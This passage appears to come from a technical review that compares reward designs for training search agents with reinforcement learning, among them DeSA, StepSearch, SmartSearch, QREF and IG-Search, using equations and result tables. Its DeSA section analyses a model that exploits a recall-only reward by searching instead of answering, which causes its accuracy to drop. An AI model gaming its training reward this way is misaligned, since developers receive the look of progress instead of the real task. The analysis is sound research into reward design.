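| 14B instruction-tuned | 43.3 | 45.6 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

The score fell in four of the twelve comparisons, three of them involving instruction-tuned models, although Jin and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The large gains were all in base models, which are worse at following instructions.

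Adding the format reward to the 3B base model trained with PPO raised its scores by only 2.0 to 2.4 points on the three single-fact test sets, but by 8.7 to 23.5 points on the four multi-hop sets. Its Bamboogle score rose from 8.8% to 32.3%. Without the format reward, the agent had scored almost the same on Bamboogle and MuSiQue as ordinary RAG with a single search. The format reward may have helped the model keep its tags in order long enough to search repeatedly, so that it could then learn from the answer reward which repeated searches led to correct answers. If so, the format reward would be useful even though it contains no information about the queries.

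The comparison somewhat favours the format reward, because Jin and colleagues chose the best of four format weights for each model size, while the answer-only runs had no such setting to tune. The answer-only scores at 3B and 7B are also identical to those in the original Search-R1 paper, so they are probably from the same runs. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a small reward for finishing with an answer even when a judge model marked it wrong. This reward had almost no effect on the paper's instruction-tuned 7B model.

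Jin and colleagues' reward equation may explain why very large format weights lowered the 7B base model's test accuracy. Among well-formed rollouts, a right answer earns only $1-\lambda_f$ more than a wrong one, where $\lambda_f$ is the format weight. Good searching therefore earns $(1-\lambda_f)(p_1-p_0)$ more than poor searching on average, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of a right answer with good and poor searching. A weight of 0.8 cuts this difference by four fifths. Larger weights also made the training reward converge faster, but this is partly an artefact because the training reward includes the reward for good tags.

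### Adding a retrieval reward

For the retrieval experiments, Jin and colleagues kept the format weights and added a reward of $\lambda_r$ for rollouts that retrieved the right answer but gave a wrong one. They tried values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for $\lambda_r$, and 0.1 worked best for both model sizes. All the models were base versions.

| Model and algorithm | Answer and format (%) | Answer, format and retrieval (%) | Change (points) |
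|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 | −4.9 |
| 3B, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 | +0.3 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 | −1.5 |
| 7B, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 | −1.0 |

Higher weights on the retrieval reward led to worse results. Jin and colleagues conclude that retrieval rewards are unnecessary, because a search that finds relevant information already helps the agent earn the answer reward. They add that rewarding a string match may restrict the agent's searches too much and steer it away from the behaviour that the answer reward alone would produce.

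This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because the agent received the bonus only when it retrieved the answer string but answered wrongly. Once the agent has retrieved the string, a correct answer receives $1-\lambda_f-\lambda_r$ more reward than a wrong one. For the 7B model, with a format weight of 0.4, this difference falls from 0.6 without the bonus to 0.5 with the smallest bonus and 0.1 with the largest, where a wrong answer receives 0.9. Accuracy would probably fall under such a reward even if retrieval rewards were useful in general. A bonus given for both right and wrong answers would keep the difference at 0.6.

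The bonus did strengthen the signal for searching. If retrieving the answer string always coincides with finding good evidence, good searching in a well-formed rollout earns

$$(1-\lambda_f)(p_1-p_0)+\lambda_r(1-p_1)$$

With the 7B weights and the invented probabilities above, a model that needs the evidence and can use it gets 0.45 from the first term and only 0.02 from the second. For a model that cannot make sense of the evidence, the second term raises the total from 0.018 to 0.110. The bonus therefore adds the most incentive to search when the model is least able to turn documents into answers, and it also reduces the reward for learning to do so. It does not distinguish a right answer based on evidence from one based on memory, because both earn 1.

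The string match is also a poor measure of evidence quality. The first query in the Burma rollout already satisfies it, so an agent that stopped there and answered wrongly would still get the full bonus. A second search for the missing family link would not increase the bonus, and a search that found only the father's name would get no bonus unless the passage also named his dynasty.

These flaws do not explain all the results. At the chosen weight of 0.1, the value of a right answer for the 3B model shrinks only from 0.8 to 0.7, which seems too little to cause a fall of 4.9 points. Jin and colleagues report one score per setting, so some of that fall may be due to chance. The small weight also does not explain why the retrieval reward hardly changed accuracy under GRPO. When every answer in a well-formed group is wrong, GRPO's rescaling turns even a small bonus into full-sized advantages,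 so the string match had plenty of influence on hard questions.

The experiment is good evidence against this particular bonus. It cannot show that the agents had already learned everything useful about searching from the answer reward, because Jin and colleagues compared the agents with and without the bonus only on exact match. The bonus may have failed to improve the searches, or it may have improved them while making the agents worse at using the results. In later work on other designs, Zhao and colleagues found that answer-only training had the best average in three of five settings, while Huang and colleagues report gains from rewarding intermediate retrieval steps.

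### Choosing the answer reward

Even a developer who rewards only answers has to decide how to score them. Jayadas and colleagues compared three ways on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters. One was exact match, as in Search-R1. Another was token F1. The third was token F1 with a format floor:

$$r=\begin{cases}\text{F1} & \text{F1}>0\\ 0.1 & \text{F1}=0\text{ and good format}\\ 0 & \text{F1}=0\text{ and bad format}\end{cases}$$

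The model was trained on MuSiQue with GRPO, using the same setup for every reward. Each reward had three runs with different random seeds, which set the question order and rollout sampling. The runs differed in length because of the computing budget, so the main comparison uses each run's best checkpoint up to step 180. The table gives average exact match over the seven test sets, in percent.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
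|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with format floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| F1 alone | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |

All nine runs far exceeded the untrained model's 9.2%. The best run, trained with F1 alone, reached 35.2% at step 310. Answer-based rewards can therefore train a useful search agent even at this size, without a larger model as a teacher during reinforcement learning.

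Exact match came last with all three seeds, although it was also the measure used for testing. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would have a 1/27 chance, or about 4%, of coming last all three times, and the chance that any one of the three rewards would do so is 11%. Jayadas and colleagues also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same test questions on which they report results, and they consider only the gap at seed 44 clearly larger than the error this could cause. The exact-match run at that seed later recovered to 31.8%, slightly above the run with the format floor. Exact match may therefore train a small model more slowly but not necessarily less well.

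Jayadas and colleagues suggest this happens because exact match gives too many groups identical scores. At the start of training, fewer than 5% of rollouts were exactly right. Even if all questions were equally hard, a 4.5% success rate would leave about 79% of groups of five with no correct answers, and differences in difficulty raise that share. Token F1 can still distinguish these rollouts by their partial overlap with the correct answer. The researchers did not record the spread of rewards within groups, so they could not test their explanation directly.

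The agents trained on exact match do not seem to have answered less accurately when they finished. Among completed multi-hop rollouts with two searches, they were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for F1 alone and 34.1% for F1 with the floor. But 22.8% of their multi-hop rollouts ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 alone and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Under exact match, a wrong answer earns zero, the same as no answer, so an agent that rarely answers correctly is seldom rewarded for finishing.

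The format floor made little difference to accuracy. It beat F1 alone by 0.9 points at two seeds and trailed it by 1.0 at the third. At seed 42, the floor raised the share of valid answers from 89.3% to 98.2%. The share of answer words that also appeared in the retrieved passages rose from 83.0% to 88.5%, but exact matches increased only slightly.

Jayadas and colleagues had expected the floor to do worse because, in an earlier pilot with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it had seemed to mask the signal for using the search tool. GRPO's rescaling could explain this. If all five answers have an F1 of zero and two rollouts are well formed, the floor gives those two an advantage of about +1.22, the same advantage that two right answers would get in a group with three wrong ones. A model that mostly fails would then learn mainly from its formatting. The larger model showed no such masking at seed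 42. However, the floor did distort the training curves. At seed 44, it produced the highest peak reward of the three but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite order for larger models. Their 7B agent averaged 42.2% when trained on exact match and 39.1% when trained on F1, and the 3B agent showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The F1 runs became unstable because the agents stopped giving answers. Subtracting 0.1 for a rollout with no search and another 0.1 for one with no answer raised the F1-trained 7B agent's average to 42.9%, slightly above exact match. Jayadas and colleagues saw no such collapse with F1 alone, and they do not know what triggers it. The best answer reward evidently depends on the model and the training set-up, and small format penalties can matter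 because they keep the agent answering.

None of the three rewards fixed the most common failure that Jayadas and colleagues noticed when they read the remaining wrong rollouts. The agents did not identify the person or thing that links one fact to the next, as Narathu does in the Burma question.

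## The case for rewarding the documents retrieved

An answer reward gives zero both to an agent that never searches for Narathu and to one that finds the page on Narathu but misreads it, though the two need different corrections. The case for a retrieval reward is that searching and answering are separate skills, so a training program should score searches on what they return. Searching well requires working out which fact is missing and wording a query that suits the search engine, while answering well requires picking that fact out of noisy passages. With only an answer reward, an agent can keep raising its score by reading better without changing its queries.

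Wang and colleagues make the fullest case for rewarding the documents retrieved. They examined how agents search when trained with an exact-match reward, then designed a two-stage training method called DeSA (Decoupling Search-and-Answering).

### Faults in agents trained on exact match

The agents were instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on the Search-R1 questions. Wang and colleagues sorted the agents' rollouts on the seven usual test sets, calling a rollout deficient if the agent never searched, sent the same query twice, or made an invalid search, meaning one with broken tags or containing only spaces or punctuation. For the 3B agent, 23.36% of rollouts were deficient. Recall in the table means that the answer string appeared somewhere in the retrieved text.

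| Agent | Rollouts | Recall (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | deficient | 43.23 | 19.78 |
| 3B | sound | 64.48 | 52.04 |
| 7B | deficient | 37.43 | 17.40 |
| 7B | sound | 67.92 | 56.90 |

Wang and colleagues take these gaps as strong evidence that exact match alone does not improve the searches along the way. But the gaps are correlations, and the two groups of rollouts cover different questions. An agent stuck on a hard question may repeat a query because its earlier searches failed, in which case the failure causes the duplicate query. Part of the recall gap also follows by definition, since a rollout with no search retrieves nothing. The exact-match figures need some caution too, because with 23.36% of rollouts deficient, they imply an overall score of about 44.5%, but the paper gives 36.0% for this agent.

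The three faults also account for a minority of the failures. Among rollouts that did not retrieve the answer string, 33.3% of the 3B agent's and 19.58% of the 7B agent's had one of these faults. In the others, the agent sent distinct, well-formed queries but still did not retrieve the string. A format reward could discourage broken tags, and a search-count reward could discourage answering without a search, but neither would help with these remaining failures. Some may involve questions that cannot be answered from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The rest are a better argument for scoring documents than the three faults are, because the form of those rollouts is already correct.

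### Searching first, answering second

In DeSA's first stage, the reward ignores the answer that the agent gives:

$$R_{\text{recall}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the retrieved text contains a reference answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second stage starts from the resulting model and rewards only exact match. The method needs no labels beyond the reference answers already in the datasets.

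Under the first-stage reward, A and B in the earlier group of five rollouts would each get an advantage of +1.22, because both retrieved a passage that names the Pagan dynasty, and the other three would get −0.82. Training would then strengthen B's searches and weaken D's search for recipes, the reverse of what the mixed reward did. The first-stage reward would still score A and B the same, although B never found the family link.

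The table compares DeSA with the answer-only agents, in percent exact match.

| Test set | 3B, answer only | 3B, DeSA | 7B, answer only | 7B, DeSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 39.7 | 37.5 | 42.9 | 46.8 |
| TriviaQA | 56.5 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| PopQA | 39.1 | 39.7 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| HotpotQA | 33.1 | 35.2 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.0 | 36.3 | 34.6 | 37.4 |
| MuSiQue | 12.4 | 13.4 | 16.1 | 19.7 |
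| Bamboogle | 23.2 | 34.7 | 40.0 | 39.5 |
| Average | 33.6 | 36.3 | 39.6 | 41.8 |

The 7B model's gain of 2.2 points is spread over six of the seven sets. The 3B model's gain of 2.7 points depends heavily on Bamboogle, where its score rose 11.5 points. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so that rise amounts to about 14 more correct answers. Without Bamboogle, the 3B gain is 1.3 points. The paper gives only one score per setting, which makes gains of this size hard to tell from chance.

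Wang and colleagues also followed the 3B agent through the two stages. The exact-match scores here differ from the averages above, perhaps because this comparison pools all the questions.

| 3B agent | Deficient rollouts (%) | Recall (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 23.36 | 59.50 | 36.0 |
| DeSA after stage one | 14.60 | 62.55 | 29.2 |
| DeSA after stage two | 6.96 | 64.50 | 40.3 |

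Stage one improved the searches but left the agent worse at answering. Surprisingly, stage two halved the share of deficient rollouts again and raised recall by another two points, with exact match as the only reward. An answer reward can evidently improve searching when the agent already searches fairly well, which is a milder conclusion than the paper's diagnosis suggests. The final recall of 64.5% is also almost the same as the answer-only agent's recall in its sound rollouts. Much of DeSA's improvement may therefore come from avoiding blunders rather than from wording ordinary queries better.

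The ablations, all on the 3B model, complicate the diagnosis further. One variant subtracted 0.2 in stage one from any rollout with a deficient search. This cut deficient rollouts to 5.09% after that stage, but recall during training fell behind DeSA's, and the final average was 34.7%, compared with 36.3% for DeSA. If these visible faults were the agent's main problem, removing most of them should have helped more. Another variant rewarded the share of retrieved documents that contained the answer. It did slightly better on TriviaQA and PopQA but worse on all four multi-hop sets, and averaged 35.4%. Multi-hop questions need some documents that do not contain the final answer, and retrieving them lowers this reward.

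The last variant combined both rewards in a single stage, weighting recall and exact match equally. Unlike Jin and colleagues' retrieval bonus, its recall reward also applied when the answer was right. This variant averaged 35.0%, so about half of DeSA's gain over the answer-only agent came from scoring retrieval at all, and the other half from doing so in a separate stage. The evidence for the second half is weak, because 0.6 points of DeSA's average come from answering about five more Bamboogle questions correctly than each variant did.

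### What happens when stage one runs too long

During stage one, Wang and colleagues measured exact match but did not reward it. Exact match peaked after about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly, while recall kept improving. They conclude that the model had begun to exploit the recall reward in ways that led to fewer correct answers.

This is unsurprising, because recall does not depend on the agent's answer. The answer's wording could simply drift, as queries can under a format reward. The reward probably also discourages answering, since another search can add the correct answer to the retrieved text but can never remove it. An agent with four turns therefore maximises its expected recall by searching in all four and never answering. This incentive would explain a sudden fall better than drift would.

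Their rule is to start stage two from the last checkpoint before exact match starts to fall. They tested it by starting stage two after 50, 100 and 200 steps of stage one. When they started after the drop had begun, the agent needed much more training to recover its ability to answer, and that training was less stable. They saved the model only every 50 steps, so the best starting point was also the earliest available, and an even earlier switch might work as well. A developer who follows the rule has to track answer accuracy throughout stage one, even though that stage does not reward it, because the recall curve alone would not have revealed the drop.

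### Scoring each search separately

DeSA still gives every search in a rollout the same credit. *StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) scores each search separately. It uses MuSiQue, whose questions come with the documents needed for each reasoning step, and trains with PPO, which can assign a different advantage to each part of a rollout.

The program records how well the agent has matched each needed document so far, starting from zero. After each search, it does the following.

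1. It turns every returned passage and every needed document into a list of word weights, in which rarer words count for more. This method is called TF-IDF. It then measures the similarity of each pair, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions.
2. For each needed document, it takes the best similarity among the new passages and counts only the improvement over the record. The average improvement is the information gain.
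3. It subtracts a redundancy penalty, the share of the new passages that an earlier search had already returned.
4. It updates the record.

The score for search $t$ is

$$r^t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(c_i^t-m_i^{t-1},\,0\bigr)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\bigl[d_j^t\in H^{t-1}\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of needed documents, $c_i^t$ is the highest similarity to document $i$ in the current search, and $m_i^{t-1}$ is the highest from earlier searches. The current search returns $k$ passages $d_j^t$, and $H^{t-1}$ is the set of passages already seen.

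Suppose the Burma question needs three documents, covering the king, the family link and the father's dynasty, and the first search matches them at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 (invented figures). Its score is 1.9/3, or 0.63. A second search, for the king's father, raises the middle match to 0.9, a gain of 0.7/3, or 0.23. If one of its three passages is a repeat, a penalty of 0.33 reduces the second search's score to −0.10, even though it found what was missing. Repeating the first query instead would score −1.

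PPO also credits a search with later rewards, including up to 1 for the answer, so the second search can still receive positive credit overall. But the penalty is large compared with what a search can gain. Each gain is an increase in the record, so the gains in a whole rollout add up to the average final match, which is at most 1. The penalty can reach 1 for every search after the first.

At the end of the rollout, the agent also receives a reward equal to the token F1 of its answer, if the format is correct, and a smaller reward for wording its queries like reference queries. Wang, Zheng and colleagues generated the reference queries in advance with GPT-4o, tested them on several search sources, and kept only those that returned valid results from at least half.

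The 3B base model averaged 29.4% exact match across the four multi-hop test sets with StepSearch, compared with 17.9% for PPO and 21.3% for GRPO with an answer reward alone. The 7B base model averaged 36.2% with StepSearch, compared with 32.2% for PPO and 30.5% for GRPO. The published 7B Search-R1 model averaged 35.5%, only 0.7 points below StepSearch, but it was trained on about nine times as many questions. Some of those questions came from HotpotQA, where it beat StepSearch by 5.2 points.

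On MuSiQue's development questions, the StepSearch agents retrieved more of the needed documents than the Search-R1 agents did, with 83.3% against 63.9% for the 3B models and 85.5% against 81.4% for the 7B models. StepSearch had an advantage because it was trained on MuSiQue, with a small document library built from that dataset.

The large gain at 3B may also have a simpler explanation. Small base models seem to gain a lot from anything that gets them to search repeatedly and in order. StepSearch reached 32.8% on Bamboogle, barely more than the 32.3% that Jin and colleagues' 3B base model reached with answer and format rewards, though the two models were trained on different questions.

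In the ablations, the parts of the reward had different effects at the two model sizes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues added one part at a time to the answer reward for the 3B model and removed one part at a time from the full reward for the 7B model. The table shows exact match in percent, averaged over the same four test sets.

| Part of the reward | 3B, with only this part added | 7B, with this part removed |
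|---|---|---|
| Wording of the queries | 19.9 | 35.7 |
| Information gain | 29.8 | 34.0 |
| Redundancy penalty | 19.0 | 31.5 |
| Gain and penalty together | 30.0 | 32.4 |

For the 3B model, the information gain accounts for the whole improvement, and the penalty adds almost nothing. For the 7B model, removing the penalty lowers performance the most, leaving the agent slightly below the one trained on answers alone. Each result comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be noise. The reward for query wording sped up learning, but without the step-by-step scores it also led sooner to incoherent output and collapse.

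Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tried rewarding the 3B agent for correct answers to the intermediate sub-questions, without scoring the documents. It averaged 28.0%, close to the 30.0% from scoring the documents. The small model may have benefited from feedback on the intermediate steps, whether that feedback was based on documents or answers.

### Asking another model to judge

An example from *SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) shows why word overlap is a crude test of whether a document is useful. The question is which actor, born on February 15, 1914, stars in the film *An Annapolis Story*. The agent's candidate is Kevin McCarthy, so it searches for "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy". The search engine returns the American politician of that name, born in 1965, and the agent gives up. When the query includes the word "actor", the agent finds the right man. DeSA's recall reward would probably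 score both searches as successes, because a page about the politician also contains the answer string.

A language model acting as judge can check whether search results are about the right person. In SmartSearch, a query scores 1 if it passes two tests and 0 otherwise. First, a rule checks novelty by counting how many of the returned documents the agent has already seen. Then a judge model checks whether the agent needed the information and whether the results contain it for the exact person or thing intended. When the final answer is right, each query that scored 0 lowers the reward by a fixed amount, down to a floor. When the answer is wrong, each query that scored 1 raises the reward by the same amount, up to a ceiling.

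The training program also rewrites bad queries and continues the rollout from the new version, so that the group contains rollouts that differ mainly in one query. With both the rewriting and the query scores in the reward, a 3B agent averaged 37.5% exact match on the four multi-hop sets. It scored 35.1% without the query scores, 35.8% without the rewriting, and 34.8% with neither. The query scores therefore added 1.0 point alone and 2.4 points with rewriting, which makes sense if they are most informative when the rollouts share everything but the query. In an earlier stage of imitation learning, Wen and colleagues used the same scores to discard example rollouts that reached a right answer through bad queries. The agent scored 31.7% when trained on the remaining 60% of the data and 28.7% when trained on all of it.

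The judge is a 3B model trained on verdicts from Qwen3-32B. On the queries from 100 rollouts, its verdicts matched those of human annotators a little over 80% of the time, compared with nearly 90% for Qwen3-32B. An agent trained this way therefore gets a wrong verdict on almost one query in five. Using Qwen3-32B for both judging and rewriting raised the agent's token F1 by less than a point, so the smaller model's extra errors seem to have done little harm.

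Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, use a judge for agents that search the live web, where no annotator has marked the needed documents. Their system, WebFilter, encourages search operators, such as restricting results to one site or to recent dates. A well-formed rollout earns

$$R=0.4\,z+0.2\,c+0.4\,\text{F1}$$

The judge, the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the reference answer and gives two yes-or-no marks. It sets $z$ to 1 if the agent's answer is right and $c$ to 1 if the operators helped the retrieval. If the sum is zero, the agent still gets 0.1 for using an operator. Output with broken format scores −1.

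The 0.1 bonus also rewards form. It raised the share of queries with an operator from under 10% to over 75%, but token F1 on Bamboogle hardly changed, from 64.9% to 64.6%. Adding the judge raised F1 to 73.1%. HotpotQA gained 4.5 points, but Natural Questions and TriviaQA each lost more than one point. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from judging retrieval, because the judge also scores the answers, with twice the weight, and Dai and colleagues did not test the two scores separately. When scoring answers, the judge can accept a correct one whose wording differs from the reference. It does not rate individual documents, so WebFilter only partly tests the idea that a program should score what a search returns.

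### Rewarding a separate query writer

*QREF* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and trains another model to rewrite its queries. The researchers first had GPT-4.1 examine 1,992 batches of queries from WebSailor, a search agent with 32 billion parameters, on the difficult questions of BrowseComp. In 47% of the batches, the queries left out a constraint that the agent already knew, were too vague, or repeated one another. Bad queries are therefore also common in an agent much larger than the ones DeSA's designers studied. The agent answered correctly in 26.8% of the rollouts with no bad batch and in 6.2% of the others. This is again a correlation, and it is weak evidence that bad queries cause wrong answers, because only 41 of the 300 rollouts had no bad batch and a hard question gives the agent more opportunities to produce one.

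The reward compares what the original and rewritten queries retrieve. Each search step in the training data has a list of people, places or things that the agent should find. A query finds an entity if enough of its top ten results (normally three) mention it. The rewriter earns 1 for an entity that only the rewritten queries find and 0.1 for one that both find. It loses 0.8 for an entity that only the original queries find and 0.2 for one that neither finds. The reward is the average over the list. For example, suppose the agent needs both Naratheinkha and Narathu, and its original query finds only Naratheinkha. A rewrite that finds both earns (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55, while one that finds only Narathu earns (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1.

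This design avoids the loss of answering ability that ended DeSA's first stage, because the rewriter never answers questions. The reward also depends on how much the rewriter improves the search, so a search that would have succeeded anyway earns little.

The rewriter, based on Qwen3-8B, learned first by imitating GPT-5.2 and then from this reward. Together with a filter that removes irrelevant results, it raised WebSailor's accuracy on BrowseComp from 10.8% to 15.6% after imitation and to 17.6% after reinforcement learning. Across two agents and four test sets, the reinforcement-learning stage raised seven of the eight scores and lowered one slightly, for an average gain of 1.9 points. That average is the best estimate of what the retrieval reward contributed, since the rest of the improvement came from imitation and the filter. Chen and colleagues also report that the reward reduced the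 share of rewritten queries with no useful results in all eight cases. For WebSailor on BrowseComp, that share fell from 71.5% to 39.3%.

### What the labels and judges cost

The methods differ greatly in what a developer has to supply before and during training.

| Method | Labels needed | Judge during training | Main added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSA | Reference answers | None | A text search per rollout, and regular checks of answer accuracy |
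| StepSearch | Needed documents and reference queries for every question | None | Building the dataset with GPT-4o and several search sources |
| WebFilter | Reference answers | A 30B model | 4,096 rollouts to judge per training step, plus live web searches |
| SmartSearch | Reference answers, and a larger model's verdicts to train the judge | A 3B model | A verdict on every query, and new searches after each rewrite |
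| QREF | Needed entities for every search step, and example rewrites by GPT-5.2 | None | Running both the old and the new queries |

Labels that are easy to make give only a coarse score, as the example of the two Kevin McCarthys shows. Detailed labels take more work and limit training to questions whose evidence someone has already identified. They can also penalize the agent for failing to retrieve a listed document that isn't in the corpus.

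Using a judge shifts work from preparation to training. Wen and colleagues found that judging and rewriting took nearly five times as long with the 32B model as with the 3B one. QREF's computing needs are easier to bound because the developer trains only the rewriter and can then attach it to several agents. On eight Nvidia H20 GPUs, imitation learning took about two hours and reinforcement learning about five, with roughly 100,000 queries.

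### Models that only retrieve

If searching is a separate skill, a company can train a model only to search. T-Tech's *T-Search* (2026) describes one such model, which has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. The model runs several rounds of searches over a fixed collection and returns a ranked list of passages, with a short justification for each but no answer. T-Tech reports training it first on examples and then by reinforcement learning "on a pure recall reward".

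The company reports an average Recall@10 (the share of relevant evidence found in the first ten results) of 61.3% across seven English and Russian benchmarks. This is 19.8 points higher than the model it started from and higher than several much larger models. The score combines three parallel rollouts, and the gain reflects both kinds of training, so it does not isolate the effect of the recall reward. Still, the result shows that a recall reward can be part of a successful training recipe well above the 7B scale of most academic experiments.

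Other companies are building similar products. Chroma (2026) has described a 20-billion-parameter search agent called Context-1. According to Machine Learning at Scale's *Your RAG stack has about a year left*, the start-up SID used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model, SID-1, solely to retrieve. Its reported recall on a mixed benchmark was 0.84, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.1. A practitioner's post, *the new agentic search models* (2026), gives a commercial reason for such models: general-purpose models search as if their tool were as good as a major web search engine, while most companies have a simpler one that covers a narrow subject.

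Academic researchers had tried the idea earlier with DeepRetrieval, which trained a query writer on recall and on NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list. *s3* (2025) criticizes these measures as "disconnected from downstream answer quality". This criticism matters less for a product that outputs a list of documents, because recall measures that output directly. But an agent that also has to answer questions can improve its recall without learning to use the documents it finds.

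## The case for rewarding how evidence is used

An agent can find the right document and still fail to answer the question. This happened in many of the failed rollouts on BrowseComp-Plus, and DeSA's first stage raised recall while the agent became worse at answering. A retrieval reward also gives full credit for the search when an agent retrieves a relevant document but ignores it and answers from memory.

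Some researchers therefore argue that training should score how much the evidence contributes to the answer. They have assessed this contribution using the agent's notes, its probability of answering correctly, what it could have answered without searching, and its written reasoning.

### Notes that contain the answer

AutoRefine, a training method from 2025, adds a step after each search. The agent reads the documents and writes short notes on them before it continues. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, build on this method and give its reward as a sum of two parts:

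$$R=\text{F1}+r_{\text{notes}}$$

The first part is the token F1 of the answer, and the second depends on whether the notes contain the reference answer. Under a recall reward, rollout B in the Burma group earned full credit because one of its passages named the Pagan dynasty. To earn $r_{\text{notes}}$, it would also have to pick that name out of the passage and write it in its notes.

AutoRefine averaged 40.5% exact match over the seven usual test sets with a 3-billion-parameter base model, compared with 31.2% for Search-R1 trained with GRPO. Formatting could explain much of that gap, since Jin and colleagues reached 38.2% with the same base model by adding only a format reward. Formatting is less likely to explain the gap with the instruction-tuned model, where AutoRefine scored 39.6% and Search-R1 33.6%, because the format reward lowered Search-R1's score with that model. But AutoRefine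 also uses F1 instead of exact match in its answer reward and gives the agent a note-taking step, so neither comparison isolates the effect of rewarding notes.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, tested a similar reward separately. A well-formed rollout earns

$$R=\begin{cases}\text{F1}+0.1 & \text{F1}>0\text{ and the agent searched}\\ \text{F1} & \text{F1}>0\text{ and the agent did not search}\\ 0.2 & \text{F1}=0\text{ and the notes contain the reference answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

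Rollout B earns 0.2 if it writes "Pagan dynasty" in its notes and then answers "Konbaung", and nothing if it never writes the name down. Like Jin and colleagues' retrieval bonus, this reward goes only to wrong answers, so an agent gains 0.9 instead of 1.1 by using its notes to answer correctly.

The 3B SIGHT agent averaged 37.3% when it was rewarded for its notes and 36.5% when it took notes without the reward. An agent that took no notes scored 36.9%, so notes helped only when they were rewarded. The reward added 1.7 points on single-fact questions but only 0.2 on multi-hop questions, which is surprising because note-taking should help most when the agent has to combine several documents. With one score per setting, differences this small could be due to chance.

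Neither method compares the notes with the documents. An agent that remembers the answer can therefore earn the credit by writing "Pagan dynasty" in its notes, even if it searched for Burmese recipes and found nothing relevant.

### A rise in the probability of the right answer

One way around this problem is to measure whether the documents change how likely the model is to give the reference answer. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so a program can compute this likelihood at any point in a rollout, without waiting for the model to answer.

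IGPO, short for information gain-based policy optimization, does this after every turn. According to Liang and colleagues, it rewards the change since the previous turn:

$$r_t=\log\pi(a^*\mid h_t)-\log\pi(a^*\mid h_{t-1})$$

Here $a^*$ is the reference answer, $h_t$ is everything in the rollout up to the end of turn $t$, and $\pi$ is the model's probability. A turn includes reasoning, a query and documents, and any of these could have caused the change.

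IG-Search tries to isolate the documents. It compares the real turn with three altered copies, in which documents and notes from unrelated questions replace the agent's own:

$$\text{IG}_t=\log\pi(a^*\mid C_t^{\text{real}})-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\log\pi(a^*\mid C_t^{\text{rand},j})$$

The rest of the context $C_t$, including the query and all earlier searches, is the same in all four versions. The program averages each log-probability over the answer's tokens so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Liang and colleagues use irrelevant documents because removing the documents would also shorten the context, which could change the probability for reasons unrelated to the documents' content. When they removed the documents instead, average accuracy was 40.3%, compared with 43.0% with the random documents.

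One of their examples asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The answer is Maximilian Wundt. The log-probability of his name was −1.82 with the real documents and −3.54 on average with the random ones, so the information gain was 1.72. The real documents raised the probability per token from about 3% to about 16%.

In another rollout on the same question, the log-probability was −2.07 after the first search and −0.41 after the second. With random documents in place of the second search's results, it was −1.15. IGPO's formula therefore gives the second turn 1.66, while IG-Search gives it 0.74. The other 0.92 came from something besides the new documents, perhaps the agent's written plan to look for Wilhelm Wundt's father.

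IG-Search adds its score only to the advantage of the tokens in the query:

$$\tilde A=A+0.3\cdot\frac{\text{IG}_t}{|Q_t|}$$

where $|Q_t|$ is the number of tokens in the query. A gain of 1.72 adds 0.086 to each token of a six-token query. This is small beside the usual GRPO advantages, but it can still favour the better query when every answer in the group is wrong. Such groups made up about 58% of the training questions at the first step and 10% at step 200.

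Liang and colleagues trained the 3B base model three times with IG-Search and three times with AutoRefine's reward alone. IG-Search averaged 43.0% and AutoRefine 40.5%, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.8 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The IG-Search agent made fewer searches per single-fact question (1.3, compared with 2.0 for AutoRefine), and the two agents made about the same number on multi-hop questions.

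*Search-G1* compares IGPO with an adapted version of Search-R1 in a shared set-up. A 3B agent averaged about 30% over four test sets with IGPO and about 24% with the adapted Search-R1, but its answers depended no more on the retrieved evidence with IGPO than with Search-R1.

### When the probability misleads

Information gain is a poor measure of a search when the model can already answer the question without searching. In one rollout, the agent searched for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed and found a passage that mentioned both 1887 and 1889. The mention of 1887 lowered the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, 1889. That probability was about 66% per token with this passage and 84% with random documents, so a sensible query had a gain of −0.24.

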